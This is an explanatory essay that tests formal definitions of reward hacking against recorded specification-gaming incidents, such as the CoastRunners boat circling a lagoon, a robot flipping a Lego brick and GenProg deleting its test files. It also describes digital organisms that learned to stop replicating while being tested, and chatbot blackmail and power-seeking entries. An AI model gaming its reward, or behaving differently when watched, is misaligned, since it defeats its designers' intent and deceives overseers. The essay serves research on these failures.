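# Lists of specification gaming incidents and formal definitions of reward hacking

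## Recorded incidents, formal definitions and how to compare them

Specification gaming happens when an AI system meets the stated objective of a task in a way that its designers did not want. Since April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public spreadsheet of examples, the master list, which she assembled from earlier lists and readers' submissions. Other researchers have tried to define the problem mathematically, usually under the name of reward hacking, to find out when it is risky to train a system on a stand-in for the reward its designer intended. Their papers cite the recorded incidents, often on the first page, but a citation does not show that a definition fits the incident. Anyone can check the fit entry by entry, though most entries do not supply all the information needed.

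### The CoastRunners boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is the original account of an incident that recurs throughout this literature. OpenAI had trained a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, to play the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not by completing the course, and the agent's reward was this score. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

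The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way. The second comparison matters more for testing a definition, because the human players might simply have played badly. If no normal run of the course can match the lagoon score, then the scoring itself favors circling over racing, and an agent that learned to race would have done worse at the task it was actually given.

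Later retellings differ in small ways. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward that designers add to guide learning, but in OpenAI's account the points were part of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes co-written by Krakovna, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, while OpenAI's post names Universe, the company's software for training and measuring agents. The 2016 post is the version to use, because anyone recording the reward and who chose it needs to know whether the points came from the game or from the researchers.

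In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, places the boat among the early, simple exploits and describes a progression from these to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. The boat's simplicity makes it useful as a first test of a definition, because the reward and the rough intention behind it are easy to state.

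### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The boat fits this definition because it satisfied the scoring rule without finishing the race. In another of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of lifting it. They use "specification" broadly to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward function.

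Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as two names for the same thing, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates them. It describes reward hacking research as the study of models that exploit a bad reward during training, and specification gaming at deployment as a finished model exploiting flaws in the task it is given. Specification gaming is the safer term for the recorded incidents because it is broader. Krakovna's announcement of the master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, covers evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function as well as learning agents that hack a reward.

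### The vocabulary of a decision problem

The formal definitions considered here all model a task as a Markov decision process. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a course on reinforcement learning, describes the parts of such a process, and the boat race has an example of each.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the boat, this would include its position, speed and heading, the positions of the other boats, and which targets are standing. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as steering left or accelerating. Transition probabilities give the likelihood of each next state, given the present state and the action. They may not depend on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. Targets come back some time after a hit, so the state has to include a timer for each fallen target. Without the timers, the chance that a target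 reappears would depend on the past.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, possibly with some randomness. "Follow the course to the finish" is one policy and "circle in the lagoon" is another. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, here the points for any target it has just hit. Adding up the rewards of one run gives the return. Since the game and the policy may both involve chance, the quantity that matters is the average over many runs, the expected return, which the literature writes J(π) for a policy π:

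J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step and E means the average. Without a last step, a boat that circles for ever would collect an unlimited score. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t, so that distant rewards count for less and the sum stays finite.

The time limit can affect which policy scores higher. Suppose that a full run of the course yields P points and then ends, while circling yields c points per step on average. After at most P/c steps in the lagoon, the circling boat has matched the racing boat's best possible score, and its lead grows from then on. In a very short game, racing might have scored higher. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the incident that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment. They think the agent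 would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. They also report a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging the enemy's shields and learned to let the shields regenerate so that they could damage them again.

The boat race involves two rewards. The proxy reward is the one the system trains on or receives a score from, here the game's points. The true reward is a reward function that would express what the designer wanted, which OpenAI never wrote down for CoastRunners. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal model of the boat race that includes both rewards. In this model, the two agree on most paths through the game but differ in the loop, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.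 The paper doesn't specify the exact true reward, which might be based on the boat's final position or its finishing time, depending on what the designers intended.

The incident fits in a small table if the true reward is even simpler, with one point for finishing and zero otherwise. In the score column, 100 is the average human score.

| Policy | Expected return, proxy reward (game score) | Expected return, true reward (1 for finishing) |
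|---|---|---|
| Follow the course to the finish | less than 120 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | about 120 | 0 |

Under a reward-relative definition, which is based on the pattern in this table, a proxy is hackable with respect to a true reward if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea and opens with the boat example. Switching from the course to the lagoon is such a change, so the example clearly meets the definition.

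The definition from Skalse and colleagues tests two reward functions in an environment and does not mention training. It describes a possibility, and they warn that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee" that hacking will happen. OpenAI recorded an event, in which a particular agent learned to circle. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, stay closer to the event. They ask whether a policy optimised for the proxy does worse, under the true reward, than a baseline of ordinary behaviour.

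### The comparison, step by step

The boat is a friendly case. Running the same check on other entries takes five steps, in this order.

1. Read the entry and the source behind it. In a copy of the master list from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the whole description of the boat race is that the agent "goes in a circle hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race". The other columns hold a title, a video link, names and references. No column gives the reward.
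2. Write the incident as a decision problem, with states, actions, transition probabilities and the proxy reward. For the boat, the fact that targets reappear has to come from OpenAI's post, and the loop makes no sense without it.
3. Supply the true reward. The entry usually hints at it ("instead of finishing the race"), but somebody has to turn the hint into a function.
4. Apply a definition to the result and note whether the incident falls under it.
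5. Compare that answer with the list. Krakovna's decision to include an incident amounts to a judgement that it is specification gaming.

In her 2018 announcement, she limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", although she concedes that the category is somewhat vague.

When the definition and the list disagree, the translation is the first thing to check. If the result flips when finishing time replaces final position as the true reward, the disagreement comes from the choice of true reward, not from the definition or the list. A mismatch that persists under other reasonable translations is informative about the definition or the list.

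### What a mismatch can show

A definition may be too narrow and leave out incidents that nearly everyone regards as gaming. Some work on robust decision-making, for instance, assumes that the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than a fixed amount in any state. Everitt and colleagues considered such an assumption, with a small bound, and noted that all four of their opening examples violate it, including the boat, whose observed reward in the lagoon is high while its true reward is zero. A definition of gaming that adopted this assumption would exclude the best-known incident in the field. Laidlaw and colleagues object to the assumption on similar grounds. They found that in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

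A definition that is too broad is harder to catch, because every entry on the master list is supposed to be a hack, and a definition that counted everything as a hack would fit them all. Catching it requires cases from outside the list that are not hacks. Krakovna and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players in 2016. It was as unexpected as the boat's circling, but AlphaGo's objective was to win and its designers wanted it to win, so a sound definition should exclude it.

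This definition has already been criticized as too broad. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". It demands so much of a safe proxy that very many proxies count as hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable doesn't settle whether the resulting policy does good or harm. That seems right, and it limits what a finding of hackability can establish about any single incident.

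Sometimes the entry may be at fault. Krakovna and colleagues place undesirable tricks and welcome novel solutions on a spectrum and say they know of no objective way to tell them apart. The list's entry on a reappearing key in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* includes a note that this may be an intended feature.

In an experiment outside the list, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a small boat-race grid and recorded both the visible reward and a hidden one that measures real progress. GPT-5-mini fell into stepping on and off a single reward tile, which they call an exploit loop, and averaged 9.43 on the visible reward and 12.66 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and did better on both, averaging 24.07 on the visible reward and 48.42 on the hidden one. The loop looks like the CoastRunners lagoon, but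 both rewards rank these two policies in the same order, and by Krakovna's own standard the loop could pass for a merely suboptimal solution.

For other entries, it is unclear whether the list or the definition should change. Krakovna's list includes "Text generator", in which a language model produced obscene text after a programming error flipped the sign of its reward. If the intended reward is taken as the true one, the proxy was its exact negative. Every policy change that raises one lowers the other, so the pair is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues discuss this kind of reward and argue that optimising it should not count as reward hacking, since a negated reward was never a reasonable proxy. Their definition excludes the case because it requires the two rewards to be positively correlated under ordinary behaviour.

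One entry like this is not enough to show whether the definition is too narrow or the list too inclusive. Several entries with a common mechanism would be better evidence. If a definition excludes most incidents involving simulator errors, for example, it is probably too narrow, but if it excludes only one unusual entry, that entry may not belong on the list.

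## Reading an entry and writing it as a decision problem

### How the master list grew

Krakovna built the master list largely by merging other people's collections into one spreadsheet with a common format, clarifying or shortening some of the summaries. The largest single source was a paper on digital evolution, in which researchers breed programs or simulated creatures by selection. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked others in the field for stories about results that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors. Another source was Gwern Branwen's online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, about a much-repeated story in which a neural network meant to recognize tanks learned to recognize the weather. Branwen concluded that this probably never happened and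 added a list of alternative examples, most with a reference to the original work.

The April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* credits 14 of its 62 entries to Lehman and colleagues and ten to Branwen. It credits a few more to Stuart Armstrong, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, who had each gathered their own examples. Most of the other entries name an individual contributor, and four came in anonymously through the list's public submission form.

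Krakovna counted 30 entries at the launch in April 2018 and 20 further contributions by the time she reviewed the project. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. The April 2024 copy has 62 entries. Growth may have nearly stopped after 2020, or the copy may reproduce an older version of the spreadsheet, since its newest incident dates from 2021. The summary on Longterm Wiki's reference page about the list, *specification gaming examples database*, gives "hundreds of examples", far more than any of these counts.

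Krakovna decides which cases go on the list by checking whether each one fits the definition of specification gaming, and she leaves out behavior that is merely surprising. In her review, she estimated that she had spent about 10 hours creating and maintaining the list, which then had about 50 entries. That is about 12 minutes per entry, which is enough to judge a summary but not to reconstruct a reward function. So when a formal definition classifies a case differently from the list, it differs from one expert's quick, informed judgement.

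Krakovna's choices from Lehman and colleagues show how the rule works. They sorted their anecdotes into four groups: fitness functions that failed to capture the researcher's goal, exploited bugs, solutions better than anyone expected, and solutions that resembled those in nature. Nearly all the anecdotes she took belong to the first two groups. However, her list has no entry for the lens more than 20 meters thick that an evolutionary algorithm designed, or for the repaired programs that slept forever to stay within a limit on processor time, though both seem to qualify. The list is therefore a selection of known cases and can't show how frequent each kind is.

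A separate spreadsheet (DeepMind, 2022) collects examples of a related problem, goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the specification rewarded only the intended behavior. These cases have no faulty proxy to write down.

### Language models and a newer format

A revised version of the master list survives on GitHub. This copy is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, but its 69 entries are the specification gaming ones. Compared with the April 2024 copy, it has nine new entries and lacks two, one about mushrooms and one about a robot vacuum cleaner.

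Seven entries in the revised copy have the label "Language model". One is the text generator with the flipped reward, under a new name. The other six are additions:

- Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that a date in December 2022 was still in the future.
- The same chatbot threatened another user with blackmail.
- Meta's Galactica, a model for helping scientists write papers, made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors.
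- A summarizing model produced gibberish after training only on ROUGE, a score that counts phrases shared with a reference text.
- Language models agreed too readily with the views of their users.
- Larger models, and models trained on human feedback, more often expressed a willingness to seek power.

The newest cases in this copy date from 2023, so it has none of the widely publicized incidents since late 2024 in which reasoning models exploited the tasks they were given. Anyone who wants to test a definition on those incidents needs another source.

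The two copies also differ in format. The April 2024 copy has eight columns but none for the reward, so a reader has to look in the description for both the reward the system optimized and the one the designer intended. The revised copy splits most descriptions into an intended goal, a behavior and a misspecified goal. In her announcement, as Longterm Wiki stored it in March 2026, Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew for help with "more structured and informative descriptions".

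This is an improvement, but the goals are phrases, not functions. For the boat race, the intended goal is to win by moving along the track as quickly as possible, and the misspecified goal is "Hitting reward blocks placed along the track". Neither phrase specifies how many points a block is worth or how long the game lasts. Other entries give less detail. In the entry about a program that made an opposing player disappear in an ice hockey game, the misspecified goal is to play a hockey video game in a simulated environment, which isn't a quantity that anything could maximize. The entry on creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves now describes a behavior that belongs to another entry, mating in order to eat the offspring.

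The Lego block entry shows how much can depend on the wording. In the April 2024 copy, the robot arm earns its reward when the bottom face of the red block rises above a certain height, so flipping the block and lifting it can score the same. In the revised copy, the misspecified goal is to maximize that height. Lifting the block high enough then scores more than flipping it, so flipping would not be the best way to exploit the reward.

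A passage from the original robotics paper, which Branwen reproduces in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, differs from both. In that passage, flipping the brick earned the arm the reward for grasping, because the researchers had measured from the wrong point on the brick. The passage also describes a reward schedule in which a grasp earned 0.25 and a finished stack earned 1. If those values applied when the arm learned to flip, stacking had the higher proxy return, and the arm had learned an easier behavior that earned only part of the reward.

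### Making the conversion

Writing an entry as a Markov decision process requires choosing the proxy reward, the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the set of policies to compare. The proxy reward is the easiest place to start because the other parts have to contain whatever it depends on. It should be the number the system received, and finding it usually requires checking the original source.

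Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and according to the entry, they grew very tall and reached high velocities by falling over. Lehman and colleagues add that speed was measured as average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The short lifetime helps to explain the exploit. A creature ten meters tall that topples once and travels about ten meters averages one meter per second over ten seconds, but only a sixth of that over a minute, and a slow walker might then overtake it. Someone who worked from the entry alone would have no reason to put a ten-second limit into the model.

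Reading the source may also show that one entry contains two problems. One entry in the list describes creatures that were supposed to jump but instead grew a long pole and flipped over. The experimenter had first rewarded the maximum height of a creature's center of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. To prevent this, he switched to rewarding the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which led to the flip. The two proxies favor different bodies, so each needs its own model.

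The states have to record whatever the rewards and transitions depend on, such as the timers for fallen targets in CoastRunners. The actions have to include the exploit, even if the designer never thought of it. In one entry, a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table moved the table instead. A model in which the arm can only push the block would leave out the incident. For the same reason, the transition probabilities should describe the environment as it ran, including any bugs, not as the designer believed it worked.

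The last choice is the set of policies. The full set contains every rule that the states and actions permit, including randomized ones. A short list of named policies is easier to handle, and many entries support nothing more because they describe only one intended behavior and one unwanted one. With a short list, however, a reward-relative definition covers only changes between the listed policies.

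### The boat race with numbers

OpenAI described the boat's behavior and compared its score with those of human players, but published no point values, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Each target is worth one point. The course has ten targets, and the run ends at the finish line. The lagoon has three targets, and the boat has time for 20 circles there before the game stops. The true reward is provisionally one point for finishing.

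| Policy | Expected return, proxy reward | Expected return, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Idle at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the course | 10 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 60 | 0 |

The third policy, idling, shows where the two rewards agree. Both rank finishing above idling, so the game score carries some information about what the designers wanted. They rank finishing and circling differently. The true reward is also the same for idling and circling, while the proxy is much higher for circling.

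A gap of 60 to 10 is much larger than the real one, since OpenAI's agent scored about 20 percent more than human players. The exaggeration makes no difference under a definition that depends only on which of two policies is better. It could matter under one that depends on how strongly the rewards correlate, so a narrower gap is also worth trying there.

Random policies fill in the space between the rows. If a boat finishes the course with probability p and otherwise circles, its expected returns are

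J(proxy) = 10p + 60(1 − p) and J(true) = p.

Each percentage point of probability moved from finishing to circling raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.01. The two rewards therefore conflict over small changes in policy as well as a complete switch.

The full set also contains a policy that the table omits, which is to circle for a while and then finish the race. If completing the course takes as long as five circles, the boat can circle 15 times and then race, which earns 45 + 10 = 55 points. Circling to the end earns 60, so it still scores highest. But if the course takes only as long as two circles, the boat can circle 18 times and then race, which earns 54 + 10 = 64 points, so the highest-scoring policy now includes finishing the race.

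If the true reward is one point for finishing, this last policy is perfect on both measures, although hardly anyone would want a boat that wastes most of the game in a lagoon. A true reward based on finishing time would penalize it, and choosing between such candidates requires a separate argument. The pair is hackable either way, because changing from racing at once to circling throughout raises the score and lowers the true return. The length of the course affects whether an agent that maximizes the score would fail to finish. OpenAI's post doesn't give the timings that would settle this, but its agent did keep circling.

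### Evolved and supervised systems

Many entries involve no agent that collects rewards step by step. An evolutionary algorithm generates candidate solutions, scores each one with a fitness function and breeds new candidates from the best. For a walking robot, an example from Lehman and colleagues, the fitness could be how far it gets before falling. Supervised training similarly selects one model, such as an image classifier, from many possible ones by its score on labeled examples.

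Both fit into a decision problem with a single state and a single step. The actions are the candidate solutions, the reward for choosing candidate x is its score f(x), and then the problem ends. A policy is a choice of candidate, or a probability π(x) for each one, and its expected return is the weighted average

J(π) = Σ π(x) f(x).

The mushroom entry is a good test of this method. According to the April 2024 copy, evolved neural networks had to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but they exploited the alternating order of the data and learned nothing about the "input images". Lehman and colleagues, who include the three researchers who ran the experiment, describe it differently. The networks controlled agents that met a series of objects and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The poisonous objects changed at random in each generation, so that agents could not inherit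 the answer and had to learn it during their lifetimes. Lehman and colleagues do not mention images, and they give a mushroom only as an example of a poisonous object.

The researchers had mistakenly presented food and poison in strict alternation. The networks that evolved had almost no internal connections. They reversed their most recent reward, and so ate every other item regardless of what it was. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order.

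For illustration, suppose an agent meets 20 items in its lifetime, five each of two harmless and two poisonous kinds. It gains a point for eating a harmless item and loses one for eating a poisonous one. An agent that learns has to try each kind once, so it eats all ten harmless items and two poisonous ones, for a score of 8. An agent that eats every other item, starting with the first, eats only the ten harmless items, for a score of 10. We can define the true reward as the average score when the same items come in random order, as they did after the researchers' repair.

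| Candidate | Score, alternating order (proxy) | Average score, random order (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat everything | 0 | 0 |
| Learn which kinds are poisonous | 8 | 8 |
| Eat every other item | 10 | 0 |

Switching from learning to alternating raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, the same pattern as in the boat race. But the single-step model puts the fault in the reward, when it was actually in the transitions, that is, in which item came next. Written out item by item, the experiment gives a point for eating food and a penalty for eating poison, which is the reward the researchers wanted. A reward-relative definition would therefore not detect the fault in the item-by-item version, because the proxy and true rewards are identical.

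So whether this entry counts as "hackable" depends on how someone writes it as a decision problem. The single-step version arguably captures the incident better, because Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification. But that version represents an error in the environment only as a difference between two scores, so a verdict of "hackable" no longer means that anyone chose a bad reward.

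The timing-attack entry has a similar structure but much less detail. A genetic algorithm for classifying images evolved a way to infer the labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive. Presumably images with the same label were stored close together, and the program could tell the locations apart by how long each image took to load. The candidates would be programs that analyze the picture and programs that time the disk. The proxy would be accuracy on the original drive, and the true reward could be accuracy after someone had shuffled the files. No figures are available for either accuracy. The entry and the nearly identical line in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* both rest on a single 2013 comment on the discussion site Hacker News, which is weak support.

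Reducing a process to one choice also leaves out how evolution moves from one candidate to the next, so the model can't show whether an exploit was easy to reach. The model also assumes that each candidate has a fixed score of its own, which is sometimes false. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scored its candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and because of how the test worked, it and every other candidate then received perfect scores. The same broken program could score zero before the deletion and get a perfect score after it. To represent this, the model needs at least two steps and a state that records whether the files still exist.

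This method does not work for some artificial life experiments. Lehman and colleagues explain that these experiments have no target outcome and no explicit fitness function, and that the digital organisms just compete for resources. The list includes a simulated world in which giving birth took no energy and one species lived largely by eating its own children. One could use the number of descendants as a proxy reward, but this reward would be invented, since no one selected the organisms by it.

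### Entries with too little to convert

A few entries have no objective that could be written down. In "Superweapons", computer-controlled opponents in the space game *Elite Dangerous* began attacking players with impossibly powerful weapons, apparently because a networking fault let them merge the properties of different weapons. Nothing in the description indicates that the opponents were maximizing anything. The *Goal Misgeneralisation* copy lists the type of system as "Unknown" and the misspecified goal as playing the game. The suffocation entry has the same weakness. It rests on one remark in a developer's blog about a survival strategy that the programmer had to remove.

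The "Model-based planner" entry describes a recurrent problem in which an agent plans with a learned model of the world and chooses plans that pass through the parts the model gets wrong. This is too general to write as a decision problem without first picking a particular experiment. The hide-and-seek entry bundles four exploits by two opposing teams, and each has to be modeled separately.

For most of the language-model cases, it is hard to show that the behavior scored well on the proxy. Both Bing entries list the misspecified goal as outputting the most likely next word given the preceding text. This may fairly describe the basic training objective, but neither entry contains evidence that a threat was a likelier continuation than a polite answer. Without that comparison, the chatbot may just have been doing badly at its objective. The entries on agreeing with users and on seeking power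 report tendencies across groups of models, so they have no single pair of policies to compare. The summarizer is the exception because its ROUGE score is a definite proxy, the gibberish came from training on that score alone, and human ratings of the summaries could serve as the true reward.

A poorly sourced entry can still be easy to write as a decision problem. The robot vacuum cleaner entry in the April 2024 copy comes from a post on Twitter. The owner rewarded speed and penalized contact with the bumper sensors, and the machine learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The proxy is speed minus bumper contacts, and a natural true reward is speed minus all collisions. If the story were invented, it would still be a fair test of a definition, which should also give the right answer for hypothetical cases, but it would not be evidence that real systems behave this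 way.

Irpan told another such story, which Branwen reproduces but both copies of the master list omit. A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room, and an episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were common and positive ones hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave immediately. Leaving gave a proxy return of 0, while staying gave a negative one. Irpan heard the story secondhand and had not seen a video of it, but his short account specifies more of the decision problem than many entries based on published papers.

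## Supplying the true reward that the entry leaves out

There are several ways to turn an entry's phrase about what the designer wanted into a true reward, and they don't always agree.

### Stated goals, repairs and outside checks

The simplest way to supply the true reward is to award a point for achieving the designer's stated goal, such as finishing the boat race. This works when the goal is an event that clearly did or didn't happen, but less well when the designer left part of the goal unstated. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, the program-repair system, on a faulty sorting program and scored candidates by whether their output was in sorted order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg made the program return an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. Anyone writing the true reward today would also require the output to contain the original numbers, but only because the incident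 revealed that this requirement was missing.

Another candidate is the reward the designer switched to afterwards. When Karl Sims's simulated creatures learned to gain speed by falling over, he let each one settle before rewarding its movement. An advantage of using such a repair is that the designer knew the project and wrote the new reward for practical use, without a definition in mind. But a repair blocks only the exploits the designer has already seen.

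An experiment on digital organisms, also in Lehman and colleagues, needed two repairs. The researcher Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop replicating during the test. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. In response, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test. Tracking replication rates along each line of descent finally solved the problem. If the test with matched inputs were taken as the true reward, this second evasion would count as wanted behavior.

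A held-out evaluation, meaning a test that played no part in training, can confirm a suspected exploit or show that the solution is valid. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem that used fewer rules than the task seemed to require. The experimenters suspected an exploit, so they ran the solution on every possible input, and it was right each time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

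However, the choice of test can decide whether a solution counts as gaming. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit did this perfectly, but it depended on the lab's temperature and on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. It would pass a new test on the same chip and presumably fail on another. Lehman and colleagues classify the circuit as a legitimate solution, while *Specification Gaming Examples* lists it as gaming.

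Human judgement can supply the true reward without anyone writing it down as a function. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is often easier to recognize a good outcome than to specify one. In one of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, evolution produced underground rock layouts that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert rejected them at a glance as chaotic piles of polyhedra. Evaluators also make mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The hand did well by the evaluator's judgement at the time, so the true reward has to be what a better-informed evaluator would have thought, and someone must then decide what that evaluator would know.

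A language-model agent's stated goal is usually a prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) treats the prompt as the proxy and the user's full intention as the true reward. It includes in that intention the constraints the user assumed and the alternatives the user had silently rejected. This seems a fair description of what people want from an agent, but nobody can observe that intention directly.

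### Inferring the true reward from the proxy

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to calculate what the designer probably wanted, using the proxy as evidence about the true reward. The method needs the proxy, the environment the designer chose it for, the other proxies the designer could have chosen, a set of possible true rewards, and a model of how an agent behaves when given a reward.

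The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behavior, by the standard of the true reward, in the environment the designer had in mind. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the expected true return of the behavior that the proxy produces in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

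P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) · P(true reward).

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each true reward seemed before anyone saw the proxy.

The boat race can serve as a small example with invented numbers. Suppose the designer pictured a course without a lagoon, where a boat can only race or idle, and had to choose between rewarding points, which makes the boat race, and rewarding saved fuel, which makes it idle. The true reward might be points, finishing or saved fuel, all equally likely at first. Points and finishing each give 1 to racing and 0 to idling, and saved fuel does the reverse. With β = 3, a designer who wanted the boat to finish would choose to reward points with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95 percent, as would a designer who cared about points for their own sake. For a designer who wanted to save fuel, the probability is about 5 percent.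 Once we learn that the designer chose points, the probabilities for the true reward become 49 percent for points, 49 percent for finishing and 2 percent for saved fuel.

The calculation has all but ruled out fuel, but it can't separate points from finishing, because both lead to the same behavior on the imagined course and differ only in the lagoon, where we need to tell them apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this uncertainty as useful because they want to make an agent cautious. In their experiments, a robot crosses a grid toward a target, and the designer's map contains no lava. In the version that represents reward hacking, two sensors agree about every square on the designer's map, but on the test map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that planned for the worst of the plausible rewards entered the lava less often than one that took the proxy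 literally. The researchers acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold.

Choosing the environment is a serious difficulty when classifying past incidents. OpenAI's agent trained in the real game, which included the lagoon. If the formula uses that game, rewarding points leads to circling, which is worth nothing to a designer who wanted the boat to finish. The same calculation then gives 64 percent to points and 33 percent to finishing, so the method counts the exploit as evidence that the designer wanted it. Many entries on the master list would have the same problem, because the exploit arose in the training environment. The definition allows the remedy, which is to use the environment that the designer imagined, but someone then has to guess what that was, which is another guess about intent.

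The method has other limits, most of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the possible true rewards can differ from the available proxies, which at least allows for a true reward that is hard to program. The original method's model of designer error is also simple, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic mistakes, which arguably include overlooking a lagoon, to future work.

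### Three true rewards for the Lego block

The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick shows how much the choice of true reward can matter. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, reasoning that it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. A grasp earned a reward of 0.25 and a finished stack earned 1. Because of a measurement error, flipping the brick also counted as a grasp.

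We assume that these values applied when the arm learned to flip, and we score only the brick's final position. One candidate for the true reward is the stated goal, with one point for a finished stack. A second is the corrected reward, which keeps the same values but measures from the right place. For the third, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the brick to be the right way up and aligned with the top of the other brick. We give half a point for each of those two conditions.

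| Policy | Proxy return | Stated goal | Corrected reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the brick alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flip the brick | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift and hold the brick | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Stack the brick | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the stated goal, no switch between these four policies raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Only leaving the brick alone has a lower proxy return than flipping it, and that achieves nothing either. The same is true under the corrected reward. With partial credit, switching from leaving the brick alone to flipping it raises the proxy return by 0.25 and lowers the true return from 0.5 to 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Which answer is right depends on whether an upside-down brick is worse than an untouched one. I think it is slightly worse, because the arm would have to turn the brick back over before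 stacking it.

Whether the pair is hackable also depends on which policies are on the short list. An arm that tries to stack but succeeds only one time in ten, and otherwise leaves the brick where it was, has a proxy return of 0.1 and the same true return under the stated goal. Switching to flipping raises its proxy return to 0.25 and lowers its true return to 0. Adding this policy to the list therefore makes the pair hackable under all three candidates, as does adding one with any other success rate between zero and one in four. Popov and colleagues' final policies stacked the brick in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials, so flipping would not have raised their proxy return, but it would raise that of a policy early in training.

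Correcting the reward to measure from the right point on the brick would not have prevented another failure from the same project. The arm avoided stacking because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a point of view from which the flip is a sign of success. A researcher testing learning algorithms wants them to maximize whatever reward they receive, even by exploiting a loophole. The proxy is then also the true reward, so no behavior can be a hack. This view doesn't fit Popov and colleagues, who hoped to use the method on real robots.

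### Outcomes that somebody may have wanted

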